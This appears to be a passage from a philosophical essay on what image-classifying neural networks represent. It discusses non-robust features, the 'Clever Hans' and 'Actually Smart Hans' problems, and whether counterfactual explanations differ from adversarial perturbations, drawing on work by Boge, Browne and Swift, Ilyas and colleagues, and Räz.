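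The comparison assumes that the change is as small for the network as it is for us. The shift hardly affects A but moves B far outside its normal range. For someone who recognised people mainly by B, that would be more like a different face than a little make-up. As further evidence that networks and people differ in this way, Boge cites a study in which heavier artificial snow hid more of the object but was not always more likely to cause a misclassification. This shows a mismatch with human vision, but we would also expect it if the network relied on real properties of pandas that people don't use.

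Boge thinks the patterns that networks learn have no content of their own. His view implies that the "cat" output works like a concept of cats when the network sorts normal photographs, but not when it classifies the perturbed dog image. On this view, the output can mislead people who use it, but no state inside the network is false.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers use the name for networks that rely on patterns specific to their training and test data. Boge adds the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network might succeed by using features that occur throughout a large body of data and are very useful for prediction, but that people find hard or impossible to recognise. Scientists could then make successful predictions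 without having the concepts to understand why they succeed.

The network is a Clever Hans if B measures one website's compression, but it may have picked out a real property of the animals if B measures a difference in fur that zoologists have never described. The two cases look the same on a shared test set, so we need experiments on what B measures to decide what the network represents.

Boge illustrates what recovering a concept might involve with SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. The network compressed the data into three internal units. One unit matched the pendulum's damping, another matched its spring constant and the third was barely active. The physicists could recognise these quantities because they already knew which ones to compare with the units. If a unit had matched an unfamiliar property, they would have had nothing to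 compare it with.

Another of his examples suggests a way to test a guess about which property a network uses. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect simulated particles, then reweighted the data so that a particle's mass no longer distinguished signal from background. In one set of simulations, the network's performance fell to chance. In another, it did so only after they also removed a difference in the angles at which particles scattered. Image researchers could similarly balance a suspected property across the classes, but they would first need to identify a property to test.

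Boge thinks the problem is worse while networks have only proxies, because a system with real concepts might be able to teach us what it had found. He allowed that attributing concepts to networks could be easier to defend if they take several kinds of input. Systems that take both pictures and text are now common, but a fluent description of a dog doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't by itself identify the feature that made the system answer "dog".

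### Explanations of a network's answers

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, start from an odd fact about a popular way of explaining automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan had her income been £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program solves

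minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where x is the actual input, x′ the altered one, d the distance between them, f the network and y′ the other decision. This is also how an attacker finds an adversarial perturbation. Yet we understand the advice about income, and the perturbation leaves us baffled.

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, suggested that adversarial attacks use the wrong measure of distance because they change many inputs slightly instead of a few inputs a lot. Browne and Swift reply that an attack that visibly changes a single pixel is no more enlightening. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that perturbed images are not really possible images, but Browne and Swift point out that people can make, print and photograph them. They conclude that counterfactual explanations differ from attacks in what the numbers mean. "Income" means something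 to the customer, but knowing how red one pixel is barely helps explain why a picture shows a building.

On their view, researchers who knew what a network's hidden units meant could give better explanations by describing changes to those units. They say that whether a unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept. They admit that many units have no clear meaning, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

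This proposal has the same weakness as the claim that a state represents whatever it tracks. A unit that carries B might correlate almost perfectly with "whiskers" in one collection because the cat pictures all came from one website. An explanation of the unit in terms of whiskers would then be easy to understand but false. Browne and Swift are right that an explanation needs terms people understand, but correlation in one collection is not enough to choose those terms. We also need to know whether changing the whiskers without changing the compression changes the unit's response.

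In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made the stronger claim that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They warned that methods that make explanations look more natural may do so by hiding features the network uses. In the example of A and B, an explanation of the answer "dog" that pointed only to A, perhaps the shape of the ears, would be easy to follow but would leave out four-fifths of the score.

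The warning is sound for explanations that only highlight what people can already see in a picture. It goes too far as a claim about all explanations, because people can understand some non-robust features. If B measures compression, "the network answered 'cat' because the file has the compression settings of site 1" is a faithful explanation and easy to understand. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's also show that people can come to understand a difference they had missed, though nobody has shown that the features involved are non-robust.

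In practice, it is hard to find the right description of what such a network represents. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) reviews methods for identifying concepts in hidden layers. Räz found evidence that networks can represent some relations between concepts, but concluded that our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited.

Ilyas and colleagues recommend building human assumptions into training so that networks rely less on non-robust features. Adversarial training does this to some extent, but it somewhat reduces accuracy and can increase reliance on backgrounds.

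Some features, such as an ensemble of 1,600 tiny measurements, may have no short description that is completely faithful. Listing every measurement would be accurate but useless to most readers. Calling the feature "the texture of the coat" would be clear, but it would leave out how much each part of the coat counts. Researchers could check how much this description leaves out by changing only the coat's texture in new pictures and comparing the network's outputs with predictions based on the description.
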